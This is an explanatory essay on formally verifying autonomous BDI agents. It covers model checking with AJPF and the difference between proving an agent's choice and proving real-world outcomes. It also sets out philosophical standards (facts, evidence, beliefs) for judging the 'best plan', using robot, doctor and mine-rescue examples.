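# Verifying agents that act on uncertain beliefs: what "the best plan to the best of its beliefs" means and what it proves

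## What is verified when an agent acts on beliefs

An autonomous system makes its own decisions and acts on them without direct human intervention. Driverless cars, unmanned aircraft and robots that inspect nuclear stores are all autonomous to varying degrees. Regulators and buyers want evidence that such a system decides well, and formal verification can supply some of it. Formal verification uses mathematical methods, mainly logic, to establish that a system meets its written specification. Dennis and Fisher's textbook *Verifiable Autonomous Systems* distinguishes it from validation, which checks whether the product meets the real need. A system can fully meet its specification and still fail validation if the specification is wrong.

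Autonomous systems are difficult to verify partly because they act on information that may be false. A robot that drives into a glass door because its sensors missed the glass may have chosen sensibly, given the information it had. One line of research has therefore aimed to prove that an agent always picks the best plan to the best of its beliefs. Such a proof covers the agent's choice but not the consequences, which also depend on other factors, such as whether those beliefs are true.

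### Agents, beliefs and plans

An agent is a system that selects actions or plans based on its beliefs about its situation. A belief is a statement, or a probability for a statement, that the agent treats as information about the world and that may be false. In the programs discussed here, a belief is an entry in a data store, such as the word "obstacle", and the term does not imply an inner life. A plan, written in advance, pairs a condition with a series of steps to take when the condition holds.

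Verifiers can examine belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents more directly than other agents. A programmer gives such an agent explicit beliefs, desires (its goals) and intentions (the goals it is now pursuing), along with a stock of plans. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) traces the model to Rao and Georgeff and describes the beliefs as possibly partial or wrong. It describes a plan as a recipe that the agent *expects* to satisfy its desires, so the agent can have false information both about how things are and about what an action will do.

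*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a wheeled rover driving from waypoint A to waypoint B in a store of radioactive waste. Its agent interprets the sensor data as an obstacle, adds that belief, drops the trip to B and heads for waypoint C. An operator can look up why, because the belief and the plan it triggered are both explicit. Explicit beliefs and plans also make a new kind of verification possible. Engineers used to ask what a system does and when. For autonomous systems, Dennis and Fisher also ask why the system chooses to do it.

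### Properties and model checking

A run of a program is the sequence of states it passes through, and a property is a precise statement about runs. Model checking automatically explores every possible run of a program or model to see whether a property holds in all of them, whereas ordinary testing examines only some runs. If a run violates the property, the model checker returns that run as a counterexample.

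AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), a model checker for BDI agents, checks the program code that the agent will run in operation. Many other model checkers work on a simplified model that somebody has to build first, and that model may differ from the program. AJPF avoids this problem but is slower. It executes the agent on a modified Java virtual machine that can return to an earlier branching point and take the other branch. Wherever the program draws a random value, AJPF follows every outcome.

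Properties must be written in an exact notation. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) defines the notation that AJPF uses, and four of its symbols are enough to begin with.

| Symbol | Read aloud | True when |
|---|---|---|
| □p | always p | p holds now and at every later moment |
| ◊p | eventually p | p holds now or at some later moment |
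| B p | the agent believes p | p is among the agent's stored beliefs or follows from them |
| I p | the agent intends p | p is one of the agent's goals and the agent has selected a plan for it |

With ⇒ for "if … then" and ¬ for "not", the formula □(B obstacle ⇒ ◊ I stop) means that whenever the agent believes there is an obstacle, it eventually intends to stop. Both B and I are tests on the agent's own data, so the formula does not refer to an actual obstacle or an actual halt. Small changes in wording can affect how useful a proof of it is.

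### An agent with two plans

*Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, 2022) explains the method with an agent that has only two plans. If it believes there is an obstacle, it stops, and if it believes there is a path, it follows it. Perception software reduces the sensor data to two statements, "obstacle" and "path", and the agent may receive either, both or neither. The agent then chooses a plan and sends a command to a separate control system, which brakes or steers. The property to check is that if the agent believes there is an obstacle, it will try to stop.

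Two statements, each present or absent, make four combinations. The agent's response to one of them depends on which plan the programmer ranked first.

| The agent believes | Plans that apply | Command if "stop" ranks first | Command if "follow" ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| no obstacle, no path | neither | none | none |
| obstacle, no path | stop | stop | stop |
| no obstacle, path | follow | follow | follow |
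| obstacle and path | both | stop | follow (breaks the property) |

A tester who tried an obstacle and a path separately would find nothing wrong with either version. The checker tries all four combinations and reports the bad one. According to Dennis, the method typically finds errors like this, where somebody got the priorities or the behaviour wrong for situations in which several things happen together. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in an earlier article also called *Verifying autonomous systems*, describe a bug that they found through a failed proof and that few people would spot by reading code. Gas from a broken fuel line can push a satellite off course, and if a request to move elsewhere arrived while their satellite agent was recovering, the agent could try to move to two places at once.

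Filling in the table doesn't require modeling distances, friction, weather or pedestrians. The road can affect this agent's choice only through the two statements, so the four rows are the same whatever the road is like.

Real agents make more than one decision, and their inputs change. In the simplest form of the check, "obstacle" and "path" come and go at random, and the check doesn't even assume that stopping affects what the agent perceives next. The checker therefore has to cover sequences of input combinations. Dennis describes a cruise-control agent with four inputs: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. These give 16 combinations each time the car acts and 256 sequences after two actions. Checking one property of this agent took 4,906 states and a little over 32 minutes. Assumptions about which inputs can occur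 together reduce the work, but they may be false too.

### Three places where things go wrong

Suppose a cardboard box lies in a robot's path. The perception software turns a camera image into beliefs, the agent chooses a plan, and the control system carries out the command. A fault at any of these steps can cause the robot to hit the box.

The agent's beliefs may be false. If the software mistakes the box for part of the path, the agent believes that there is a path and no obstacle, and it follows the path into the box. The program still passes the check, because the agent gave the correct command for those beliefs. A shadow can also produce the false belief "obstacle" and make the robot stop unnecessarily, which is a nuisance on a footpath and could be dangerous in traffic.

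The agent may choose wrongly given its beliefs. In this case, the perception software has worked and the agent holds both beliefs, but it drives on because a plan is badly ranked. This is the failure that the check covers, and the checker looks for it by trying every combination of inputs.

The action may also fail. The agent believes there is an obstacle, selects the right plan and sends the stop command, but the wheels slide on wet leaves. The program again satisfies the property, which requires only that the agent *try* to stop.

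A verified property of an agent's beliefs can hold even when the robot has not done what the agent believes it has. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes a safety agent for a four-wheeled inspection robot intended for nuclear sites. The robot was required to stop immediately when it detected an obstacle within 5 cm. The agent has a single plan, triggered by the belief "too close", and AJPF confirmed the property □(B too_close ⇒ ◊ B stopped), which means that whenever the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped. But in the published program listing, the plan adds the belief "stopped" directly after the step that sends the stop command. The formula therefore comes true once the plan has run, even if the wheels are still turning, so the result does not establish that the brakes work. It does not establish that the laser scanner works either,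 because the team deliberately left sensor noise out of the check.

Benjumea and colleagues looked for evidence on the remaining steps elsewhere. They proved separately, on a model of the software that relays commands to the motors, that a stop request replaces every velocity command with zero. In a laboratory with cones and barrels, some of which they moved during the run, the robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold. They add that stopping does not guarantee a safe state, since the robot may stop beside a hazard. If that happens when the belief was true, the choice obeyed the rule and the brakes worked, then the fault is in the rule, which is a matter for validation.

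Quartey (2026) makes a similar division in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a dissertation on robots that combine learned models with symbolic planning. He asks whether the robot understood what the user meant, whether its actions had the intended effects, and whether its internal picture of the world still matches reality. The second question corresponds to the misfired action and the third to the false belief. The first does not apply to the obstacle agent, which takes no instructions, but it matters a great deal for robots that people command in ordinary language.

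### Why verify the choice

That the check leaves out false beliefs and misfired actions is deliberate. In their 2013 article Fisher and colleagues proposed to verify what an agent tries to do and why, and to give up the attempt to verify everything that results. The aim is to show that the agent always pursues its goals "to the best of its knowledge/beliefs/ability" and never deliberately picks an option that it believes will end badly. Any guarantee obtained in this way is about the system's decisions and not about their overall effects. Fisher and colleagues put the safety half of the idea into one formula, in which φ stands for anything the agent might set out to achieve:

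B(φ ⇒ ◊bad) ⇒ □¬Iφ

The formula means that if the agent believes that achieving φ eventually leads to something bad, then it never intends φ. It does not restrict an agent that lacks this belief. In one of their examples, a robot searches rubble for survivors, and they verify that if it believes it can leave, then it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. They still consider the program correct even if the robot's sensors miss a person under the debris, because the program made the best decision it could with the information it had.

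Their main reason is practical. No model of the real world is exact, so nobody can say for certain what an action will bring about. Dennis, Fisher and their co-authors add in *Practical Verification* that modelling a whole system together with its surroundings requires simplifications and assumptions. These end up deep inside an executable model, where users cannot see them and even the modellers may lose track of them. Suppose a team did model the road for the obstacle agent, with brakes that always halt the robot within half a metre and obstacles that never appear closer than two metres. The checker might then report that no collision ever occurs. That result would depend on both numbers, but a customer who read only the result would not know this. A check on choices alone includes no such numbers, so anyone who wants to make a claim about collisions must state the assumptions about brakes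 and obstacles openly, where others can dispute them. Quartey has the same worry about newer robots, in which assumptions can be hidden inside learned components.

Fisher and colleagues' other reason is a comparison with people. We regard someone as acting safely if they take account of all the information they have and competently make the safest decision they can see. Arguments for certifying aircraft usually just assume that a properly informed pilot will act to preserve safety, whereas we can examine an agent's decisions directly. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because licensing authorities also test a pilot's eyesight, and sincerely believing that the road was clear does little to excuse a driver who never looked. The 2013 article allows for this by separating the question of whether the system chooses correctly given its beliefs from the question of how accurate those beliefs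 are, and it analyses only the first. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, likewise holds that an agent's trustworthiness depends not only on its behaviour but also on how it uses its knowledge to make decisions.

The check can still help explain an accident. If the obstacle agent's robot hits a box while running the code that passed the check, an investigator can rule out the possibility that the agent believed there was an obstacle and never tried to stop. Fisher and colleagues consider the difference between knowingly and unknowingly causing danger important, partly because the public may care about it.

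After such a check, the robot's maker can defend the statement that whenever the agent believes there is an obstacle, it tries to stop. This is a choice claim, which describes what the agent selects given its beliefs. Customers and regulators are more likely to want a world claim, which describes what happens outside the agent, for example that the robot does not run into things.

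## Choosing what "best" is measured against

A rule such as "if you believe there is an obstacle, stop" names the required action, so a checker can compare the agent's command with it. A claim that an agent picks the *best* plan is harder to check, because someone must first specify how to score the plans and what information to use. Moral philosophers have argued about which information to use since at least the 1930s, usually by asking what a person ought to do when they don't know all the facts. Their examples involve doctors and rescuers, but the same problem arises for any system that scores its options on incomplete information.

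### Facts, evidence and beliefs

Zimmerman, in *Living with Uncertainty* (2008), describes a physician, Jill, who can treat a patient's skin complaint with any of three drugs, X, Y and Z. X would in fact be best for the patient. Jill believes that Y would be best. The evidence available to her supports Z, but she has not taken proper account of it. For each drug, there are reasons for saying that it is the one she ought to give.

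The philosopher Derek Parfit gave each of these answers its own sense of "wrong", and later of "ought". *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, sets out his definitions. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if we knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if our beliefs about those facts were true. For the evidence-relative sense, we suppose that the person holds the beliefs for which the available evidence provides decisive reasons, and that these beliefs are true. The act is wrong in this sense if it would then be wrong in the ordinary one.

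The same distinction applies to plans. The objectively best plan scores highest given the facts, or given the true probabilities where the outcome depends on chance. For Jill, this is drug X. The belief-relative best plan scores highest given the agent's actual beliefs, which for Jill is drug Y. The evidence-relative best plan scores highest given the beliefs that the available evidence supports, whether or not the agent holds them. For Jill, this is drug Z.

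The Philosophers' Magazine article also asks whether one sense of "wrong" would be enough if we always said what it takes as given: wrong given all the facts, or wrong given only her beliefs. It concludes that "given only" makes no clear sense, because a few facts never settle what someone ought to do. If we know only that a woman made a promise, we can't say whether she ought to keep it, since it matters whether she made it freely. A BDI agent partly avoids this difficulty because it has a definite store of beliefs, and its program fixes what it does for every possible store, including when it has no belief on some relevant matter. But whoever scores the plans must also say which plan is best for every set of beliefs the agent might hold.

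### A drug that the doctor knows is not the best

Jill's belief about drug Y is false, but the doctor in a case from Jackson's (1991) *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* makes no mistake and only lacks information. Drug A will relieve the patient's condition without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but the doctor cannot tell which is which and thinks each is equally likely to be the cure. The illustrative scores below are 90 for relief, 100 for a cure and −1000 for death.

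| Drug | Score if B is the cure | Score if C is the cure | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| B | 100 | −1000 | −450 |
| C | −1000 | 100 | −450 |

The expected score is the sum of each possible score multiplied by its probability. For drug B this is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1000) = −450, far below drug A's 90, so A is the right choice by the doctor's beliefs. If p is the probability that B is the cure, B beats A only when 100p − 1000(1 − p) is greater than 90, so the doctor would have to be more than 99% sure of B.

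She also knows that A is not the objectively best drug, because whichever of B and C is the cure scores 100 and A scores 90. So "best by its beliefs" does not mean "believed to be objectively best". If we told the doctor to give only a drug that she believes to be objectively best, she could not give any of the three, because she believes that A is not the best and has no settled belief about B or C. Telling her to give the drug that is *most likely* to be objectively best would be worse. A has no chance of being the best and B and C have an even chance each, so she would have to gamble with the patient's life. In *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) rejects this second reading as too simple and recommends the act with the greatest expected goodness.

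The probabilities in the table describe what the doctor knows, not how the drugs work. Either B or C is already the cure. Suppose instead that B and C each cured half of all patients and killed the other half, through a process nobody could predict. Then drug A would also be the objectively best choice, because the objective standard uses true probabilities when the outcome really is a matter of chance.

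An expected score depends on how good or bad the outcomes are as well as on their order. If the wrong drug caused only a rash, with a score of 85, the outcomes would still rank as cure, relief, wrong drug, and the odds would still be even. But the expected score of B would now be 92.5, and the doctor should take the gamble. Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, make this point with a driver at a blind crossing on a country road. The road is very probably clear, so speeding through is very probably the best choice in light of all the facts, yet the driver ought not to do it. If the hazard were a mud puddle, speeding through could be acceptable, even with the same odds and the same ranking of outcomes. A verifier who has only a ranking therefore can't always work out which plan is best by the agent's beliefs.

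Choosing the scores is a judgement, and it can be mistaken. Suppose drug A kills one patient in ten thousand and somebody scores a death at minus ten million. The expected score of A falls to about −910, which implies that the doctor should refuse to treat anyone. Zimmerman recognises this difficulty. According to a review of his later book, *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, he tells people to choose their "best bet", which is often but not always the act with the highest expected value.

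Jackson's case also exposes a gap in Fisher and colleagues' safety formula, which rules out only what the agent believes *will* end badly. The doctor believes only that drug B *may* kill the patient, so an agent in her position could give drug B without violating the formula.

### The miners

A similar case comes from a footnote in Regan (1980), *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*. Parfit built on it, and this version is from Kolodny and MacFarlane. Ten trapped miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and the rescuers don't know which. Floodwater is coming, and they have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. All ten miners live if the rescuers block the right shaft, all ten drown if they block the wrong one, and one drowns if they block neither, because both shafts then fill halfway. With even odds, blocking a shaft saves five miners on average and blocking neither saves nine. The rescuers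 ought to block neither, although, as Parfit remarks of his own version, this choice is certain to be objectively wrong.

Here the scores are lives, so nobody has to make them up. The miners case also shows how reasoning with rules can go wrong. While deliberating, the rescuers would naturally accept that they ought to block shaft A if the miners are in A, and that they ought to block shaft B if the miners are in B. Since they know the miners are in one or the other, it seems to follow that either they ought to block A or they ought to block B, which contradicts the conclusion that they ought to block neither.

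After considering several solutions, Kolodny and MacFarlane take the drastic step of giving up modus ponens, the rule for inferring q from "if p then q" and p, for conditionals of this kind. On their account, a statement about what someone ought to do is true only relative to a body of information. The words "if the miners are in shaft A" temporarily add that fact to the information. The rescuers ought to block A relative to this enlarged information, but they ought not to relative to the information they actually have, even if the miners are in shaft A. Modus ponens remains safe when we already know p, and when q does not depend on anyone's information. Caso (2026) takes a different approach to the problem in *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*.

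A team that writes requirements for a rescue robot could make the same mistake. An expert tells them to block A if the miners are in A and to block B if they are in B, and they conclude that a correct robot always blocks one of the shafts. They can avoid this by writing the conditions in terms of beliefs, so that the robot blocks A if it *believes* that the miners are in A, and likewise for B. If the robot believes only that the miners are in one of the two shafts, neither rule applies, and it is free to leave both open. Kolodny and MacFarlane discuss similar rules, with "know" in place of "believe". They consider it a drawback to retreat to such rules, because people find the factual versions natural, but this matters much less for a specification than for a theory of ordinary language.

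Weakening a correct requirement can also cause problems. On the objective standard, the rescuers know that either they ought to block A or they ought to block B. Spencer (2021), in *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'*, infers that they can know that they objectively ought to block *a* shaft, even though doing so would be reckless in their position. *Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts* (2020) replies that they cannot know this, because blocking the wrong shaft is also a way of blocking a shaft. Whichever view is right, a tester who checks only that the robot blocked a shaft would pass a robot that drowned all ten miners as well as one that saved them.

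### The case for the facts

Objectivists hold that what we ought to do depends on the facts, not on our beliefs or evidence. Spelman, in *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief*, points out that philosophers have traditionally stated all three leading theories of ethics in an objectivist form, and Graham (2021), in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, tentatively defends the view. Even Parfit, who thought we should aim at what is right given our evidence, gave objective rightness priority in theory, as the ideal. The calculation for the doctor supports this priority, since we can't compute an expected score without first scoring the outcomes.

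Advice gives objectivists a strong argument. Suppose a rescuer says she ought to leave both shafts open, and a man who knows where the miners are replies, "No, you ought to block shaft A." He seems to be correcting her answer to the same question. If her question had been about what was best by her own evidence, his reply would make no sense, because she had already answered it correctly. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, whom Kolodny and MacFarlane quote, wrote that when someone asks for her moral advice, she sees it as her job to find out what is the case, not merely what the person believes.

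Defenders of the agent's own perspective answer that the rescuer gains new evidence when she hears the reply, and blocking A becomes the best choice by that evidence. Kolodny and MacFarlane reject this answer for two reasons. It would mean that the two people never disagreed, although the adviser said "no". It also fails if the rescuer has good reason to distrust the adviser, because she then learns nothing from him about where the miners are. His advice would then be false on this view, even though he could rationally believe it.

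But advisers don't always know all the facts. In a second version by Kolodny and MacFarlane, the adviser doesn't know where the miners are but knows more about how the water will flow. If both shafts stay open, the first rush of water will collapse a clay wall, seal shaft A and flood B. If the rescuers sandbag A, the sandbags will eventually give way and half the water will go into each shaft. If they sandbag B, all the water will go into A.

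| Action | Miners saved, by the rescuer's information | Miners saved, by the adviser's information |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 if they are in A, 0 if in B | 9 either way |
| Block B | 0 if they are in A, 10 if in B | 0 if they are in A, 10 if in B |
| Block neither | 9 either way | 10 if they are in A, 0 if in B |

This adviser will also say, "No, you ought to block shaft A", and the correction sounds just as natural. Yet blocking A is certainly not the objectively best choice, because it would be better to block neither shaft if the miners are in A, and to block B if they are in B. The adviser has better information than the rescuer but does not know all the facts. The way people give advice therefore shows that an agent's present information does not settle what it ought to do, but it does not show that the agent should choose by the facts.

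Kolodny and MacFarlane's account doesn't directly cover how to judge a choice that is best only according to a false belief, because they treat a body of information as a set of *known* facts, which can't include anything false. The rescuers, like Jackson's doctor, lack information but aren't mistaken. This limit matters for machines because a robot can be mistaken, for example when it takes a cardboard box for part of the path.

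Zimmerman argues against objectivism in a different way. He first rejects the suggestion that Jill ought objectively to give X, subjectively Y and, by the evidence, Z. Jill wants to know which drug to give, and three answers don't help her, so there must be one "ought" that a conscientious person cares about. A conscientious person, he says, does not deliberately do what she believes to be wrong. But a conscientious doctor in Jackson's case gives drug A. Zimmerman concludes that objectivism is false, because if it were true, she would be doing something she knows to be wrong.

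Graham has a good answer to this. A conscientious person cares how serious a wrong would be, and will accept a minor wrong for certain to avoid the risk of a terrible one. The doctor can then give drug A while believing that doing so is, objectively, slightly wrong. *Some Critical Comments on Zimmerman's Ignorance and Moral Obligation* also attacks the premise about conscientious people, using cases in which someone is unsure about morality itself. *A consequentialist distinction between what we ought to do* (2008) proposes a compromise in which we ought to *do* what has the best actual result but ought to *try* to do what has the best expected result.

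Zimmerman and Graham agree that a conscientious doctor may give drug A, but disagree about whether to call that choice wrong. Zimmerman's demand for a single answer is reasonable for Jill, who has to give her patient one drug. A verifier does not have to choose a drug, so it can measure the same choice against more than one standard, as long as it reports which standard it used for each result.

However, using only the objective standard would be a serious mistake. If testers ran Jackson's case a thousand times and passed an agent whenever its choice was objectively best, an agent that always gave drug A would fail every trial, even though it would relieve all thousand patients. An agent that picked B or C at random would pass about half of its trials while killing about five hundred patients. A developer who trained or selected agents by this test would therefore get the agent that picks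 at random.

### Agents that ignore their evidence

A different weakness of the belief-relative standard is that it can approve acts based on unreasonable beliefs. Jill gives her patient drug Y because of a belief that her own evidence does not support, and by that standard she has chosen correctly. In his 1988 manuscript, Parfit instead defined the subjectively right act by what the agent has *reason* to believe, and he added in a note that unreasonable beliefs cannot justify what someone does. The Philosophers' Magazine article gives the example of a person who notices that a baby's candy is labeled "poisonous to infants" but fails to conclude that the baby is in danger. A reviewer of *Living with Uncertainty* imagines a scholar with an unjustified bias against a colleague. If the scholar believes that he ought to write an inaccurate and inflammatory review of the colleague's book, then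 on the belief-relative view he is obliged to write it.

The problem is worse for machines, because a developer can build the negligence in. Suppose the obstacle agent's perception software discards every laser reading. The agent never believes there is an obstacle, so it never stops and never breaks its rule. Unjustified confidence has a similar effect. Suppose an agent in the doctor's position is 99.5% sure, for no reason, that B is the cure. It calculates an expected score of 94.5 for B and 90 for A, so it gives B. That is the best plan by its beliefs, but half of its patients die if the odds are really even.

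The moral philosopher W. D. Ross abandoned the objective view in the 1930s and defended the belief-relative standard. One of his arguments was that we can always know whether we are meeting our obligations, and that we can always know whether we are doing what we believe to be best but never whether we are doing what is in fact best. Zimmerman replies that the claim about obligations is highly controversial and needs its own argument. He also points out that it cannot help settle which view is correct, because nobody could know they had met an obligation without already knowing what obligations depend on.

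Ross's argument is much stronger when applied to verification, because a checker can read a BDI agent's beliefs but not the facts about a future road. This is a good reason to check the agent's choice against its beliefs, but it does not make that check sufficient.

The evidence-relative standard gives the right result in all of these examples. Jill fails because her evidence indicated drug Z. The robot that discards its laser readings fails whenever it drives on despite readings that supported "obstacle". The overconfident agent fails because its evidence supported even odds. Jackson's doctor still passes when she gives drug A. An agent that reads its evidence properly also passes if it has bad luck, such as a false reading from a clean, recently tested sensor.

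This kind of standard requires someone to say what the evidence is and what it supports. Zimmerman defends a version based on the evidence *available* to the agent, which he distinguishes from the evidence the agent actually uses. But in a passage that the reviewer quotes, he admits that he has little to say about what makes evidence available. The reviewer calls this a serious drawback, and it would be one when testing a robot. A laser reading in the robot's memory is presumably available, but it is less clear whether to count a picture it would have taken by turning its camera, or a map it could have downloaded. A tester who counts the map could fail a robot that another tester would pass.

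People can agree on the data and still disagree about what the data support. If a dark patch appears in three camera frames out of twenty, somebody must decide whether that supports the belief "obstacle", and the answer depends on how often such patches have turned out to be shadows. A verifier who makes this judgement is comparing the agent's beliefs with the verifier's own, which may also be false. The philosopher Fred Feldman raises a related doubt about utilitarians who judge acts by their expected results because people cannot work out which act will actually turn out best. He argues that using expected results does not remove the difficulty. A development team can reduce disputes by writing down in advance which data count and what follows from them, for instance that an object in two consecutive laser scans is an obstacle. The verdicts are then definite, but their reliability depends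 on the quality of the rule.

A verifier needs a list of the available plans and a way to score their outcomes under every standard. The table shows what else each standard requires and how to read the result.

| Standard | What else the verifier needs | What a pass means | What a fail means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts (objectively best plan) | The relevant facts, or the true probabilities where the outcome is a matter of chance | No available plan was better. The agent may have been lucky. | A better plan existed. The agent may have had no way of knowing which one it was. |
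| Evidence (evidence-relative best plan) | The evidence that counts as available, and a rule for what it supports | The agent chose the plan that its evidence favoured. The evidence may have been misleading. | The agent misread or ignored its evidence, or chose badly given its beliefs. Otherwise the verifier's rule is wrong. |
| Beliefs (belief-relative best plan) | The agent's beliefs, including any probabilities | The agent chose well if we take its beliefs as they are. Those beliefs may be false or careless. | The agent chose badly by its own beliefs, so the fault lies in how it chooses. |

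## Writing the property to be checked

A verifier who checks an agent's choices against its beliefs must state the requirement as an exact formula, and small changes in wording change what a proof establishes. In *Practical Verification*, for example, Dennis and colleagues replace the usual safety property □¬bad, which means that nothing bad ever happens, with □B ¬bad, which means that the agent always believes that nothing bad happens. But they explain the new formula as meaning that the agent never believes that something bad happens, which would be □¬B bad. An agent with no beliefs on the subject satisfies □¬B bad but not □B ¬bad.

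### Six wordings and two robots

Suppose a delivery robot can reach a door by crossing a floor panel or by taking a longer route around it. The panel is rotten, and any robot that crosses it falls through. Two robots cross it. One falsely believes that the panel is sound, and therefore that crossing is safe, that it will not fall and that the longer route is no better. The other has no beliefs about the panel, the safety of either route or which route is better. Neither robot has a sensor that could change its beliefs, even after the fall.

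In the formulas below, "A cross" means that the robot crosses the panel.

| Property | Formula | Robot with a false belief | Robot with no belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing bad ever happens | □¬fall | fails | fails |
| It always believes that nothing bad happens | □B ¬fall | holds | fails |
| It never believes that something bad happens | □¬B fall | holds | holds |
| It acts only if it believes the act safe | □(A cross ⇒ B safe) | holds | fails |
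| It never picks an act it believes unsafe | □(B unsafe ⇒ ¬A cross) | holds | holds |
| It picks a plan only if it believes no available plan better | □(A cross ⇒ B none_better) | holds | fails |

The mistaken robot fails only the property "nothing bad ever happens", because the other five don't depend on the floor itself. They concern the robot's beliefs and choices, so checking them cannot show that a belief is false.

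The robot with no beliefs satisfies "never believes that something bad happens" and "never picks an act it believes unsafe" because it has no belief that could violate either. It fails the remaining belief properties, which require it to hold a belief. The second property is still worth checking because it rules out a robot that believes the panel will give way and crosses anyway, the kind of deliberate choice that Fisher and colleagues most want to exclude. But satisfying that property doesn't show that the robot ever considers the floor.

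Requiring the robot to believe that the act is safe is stricter, but the robot must then stop whenever it lacks information, and a robot that never moves satisfies the requirement. One remedy is to add a property about progress, such as Luckcuck and colleagues' example that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location.

"Always believes that nothing bad happens" has a different drawback, because an agent can violate it just by noticing that something bad has happened. Fisher and colleagues wanted to show that a satellite always believes it is on its path. They could not, because outside events may push the satellite off its path, and an agent that notices this should stop believing it is on the path. They proved instead that an agent that believes it has left its path eventually intends to return.

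If every available act is unsafe, a rule against unsafe acts permits none of them, but the agent can still follow a rule to choose the best available plan. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) notes that many systems only class each choice as ethical or not, and contrasts them with an agent that picks the least bad option when all are unethical.

The word "better" in the property has to mean a higher expected score by the agent's own beliefs, not objectively better, as the case of Jackson's doctor showed. The wording "It believes no available plan better" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the agent believes that none is better, as in the table, or merely that it does not believe that any is better. The robot with no beliefs passes only on the second, looser reading.

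Both kinds of wording appear in formulas that verifiers have checked. Fisher and colleagues tested the agent of an unmanned aircraft against three of the Rules of the Air, which pilots in Britain must follow. One rule forbids taxiing without permission. Its formula requires that whenever the agent believes it is taxiing, it believes it has clearance, so an agent that has heard nothing fails. Another rule requires pilots near an aerodrome to make all turns to the left unless told otherwise. When the agent believes it is turning near an aerodrome and has no belief that anyone has told it otherwise, the formula for this rule requires only that it has no belief that it is turning right. An agent with no belief about its direction therefore passes, even if it is turning right. A lost radio message from the tower has the same effect on this formula as no message.

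### The property language of AJPF

Besides belief (B) and intention (I), the AJPF notation has three other kinds of basic statement.

| Statement | True when |
|---|---|
| G f (goal) | f is one of the agent's goals |
| A f (action) | the most recent action to change the environment was f, and this agent took it |
| P f (percept) | f is true in the environment in which the agent runs, which may be a simulation |

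A verifier can combine all five kinds using "not", "or" and operators for time such as "until". These can also express "always", "eventually" and "if … then". For example, Dennis and colleagues specify that if a rescue robot believes it has found a trapped human, then eventually it either believes the human is free or intends to free them. They write this as B found_human ⇒ ◊(B is_free ∨ I make_free), where ◊ means "eventually" and ∨ means "or".

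By the definition of A, "A cross" stays true after the robot has crossed, until another action changes the environment. Suppose a robot believes that the panel is sound, crosses it, detects a creak and then believes that crossing is unsafe. "A cross" and "B unsafe" are now both true, so □(B unsafe ⇒ ¬A cross) fails, although the robot never chose an act that it believed unsafe at the time. To avoid this false alarm, the programmer can have the agent store its choice as a belief when it chooses and delete that belief afterwards.

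The language also allows only a single simple statement about named things after B, such as at(3,4), with no "not", "if", "always" or "every" inside it. AJPF can therefore check □¬B fall, where "not" stands outside the belief, but not □B ¬fall, for which the programmer has to create a separate entry such as "no_fall". AJPF does not treat "fall" and "no_fall" as opposites, so a badly written agent could believe both. The language also cannot express Fisher and colleagues' formula about never intending what leads to something bad, because the formula places a whole "if … then eventually" statement inside B.

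BDI programs often derive one belief from the absence of another, which can remove the difference between having no belief and believing that all is well. If the robot with no beliefs had a rule that a route is safe unless it believes the route unsafe, it would believe that crossing is safe. It would then satisfy "acts only if it believes the act safe". A verifier therefore has to read the rules that produce a belief as well as the formula that mentions it.

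### Comparing plans without the word "every"

"No available plan is better" is a statement about every plan, which the language cannot express directly. One solution is to name all the alternatives in the formula. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) did this in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* for a component that simulates how each possible action would affect a robot and nearby humans, then selects the least harmful actions. In their check, the component chose between four abstract actions, a₁ to a₄. Each action could have any combination of four outcomes: a human falls into a hole, the robot falls in, a human has a collision, or the robot has one.

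They verified that if the component selects a₁ and predicts that a₁ leaves a human in the hole, then it predicts the same for a₂, a₃ and a₄. The formula names each alternative separately, so adding a fifth action would make it longer, and other outcomes need their own formulas. The team also had to change the component to store its predictions and selection as beliefs so that the formula could refer to them in AJPF.

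The same work gives a clear example of a proved property that differs greatly from the outcome people care about. On a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle, a robot tries to reach a goal while two humans may walk towards the hole. The team could not verify that the humans never fall in. They did verify, for each human, that if the robot believes the human is in danger and believes it has a safe path to them, then it never believes they have fallen in. Yet when the team used a second, probabilistic model checker, they calculated a chance of about 72% that the second human falls in. The two results are compatible because in the fatal situations the hole lies between the robot and that human. The robot then has no safe path, so the property's condition is not met and the property holds even though the human falls in.

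The other way to handle comparisons is to have the agent make them and store the result as a single belief, which a short formula can then refer to. The best-known result about choosing the best plan relies on this method.

### ETHAN, an aircraft agent that ranks its plans

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) report in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* that they can verify that their agent carries out the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". The agent controls an unmanned aircraft and is written in ETHAN, a BDI language. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, also by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes the first version of ETHAN in detail.

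In normal operation, the agent uses its ordinary plans, which the team assumes to be ethical. If no plan applies, or the one it has tried is not working, it requests new ones from a separate route planner. The planner labels each new plan with the ethical principles it might breach, such as "do not collide with people". The agent then picks the plan with the least serious breaches, leaving out any plan it has already tried for the same goal.

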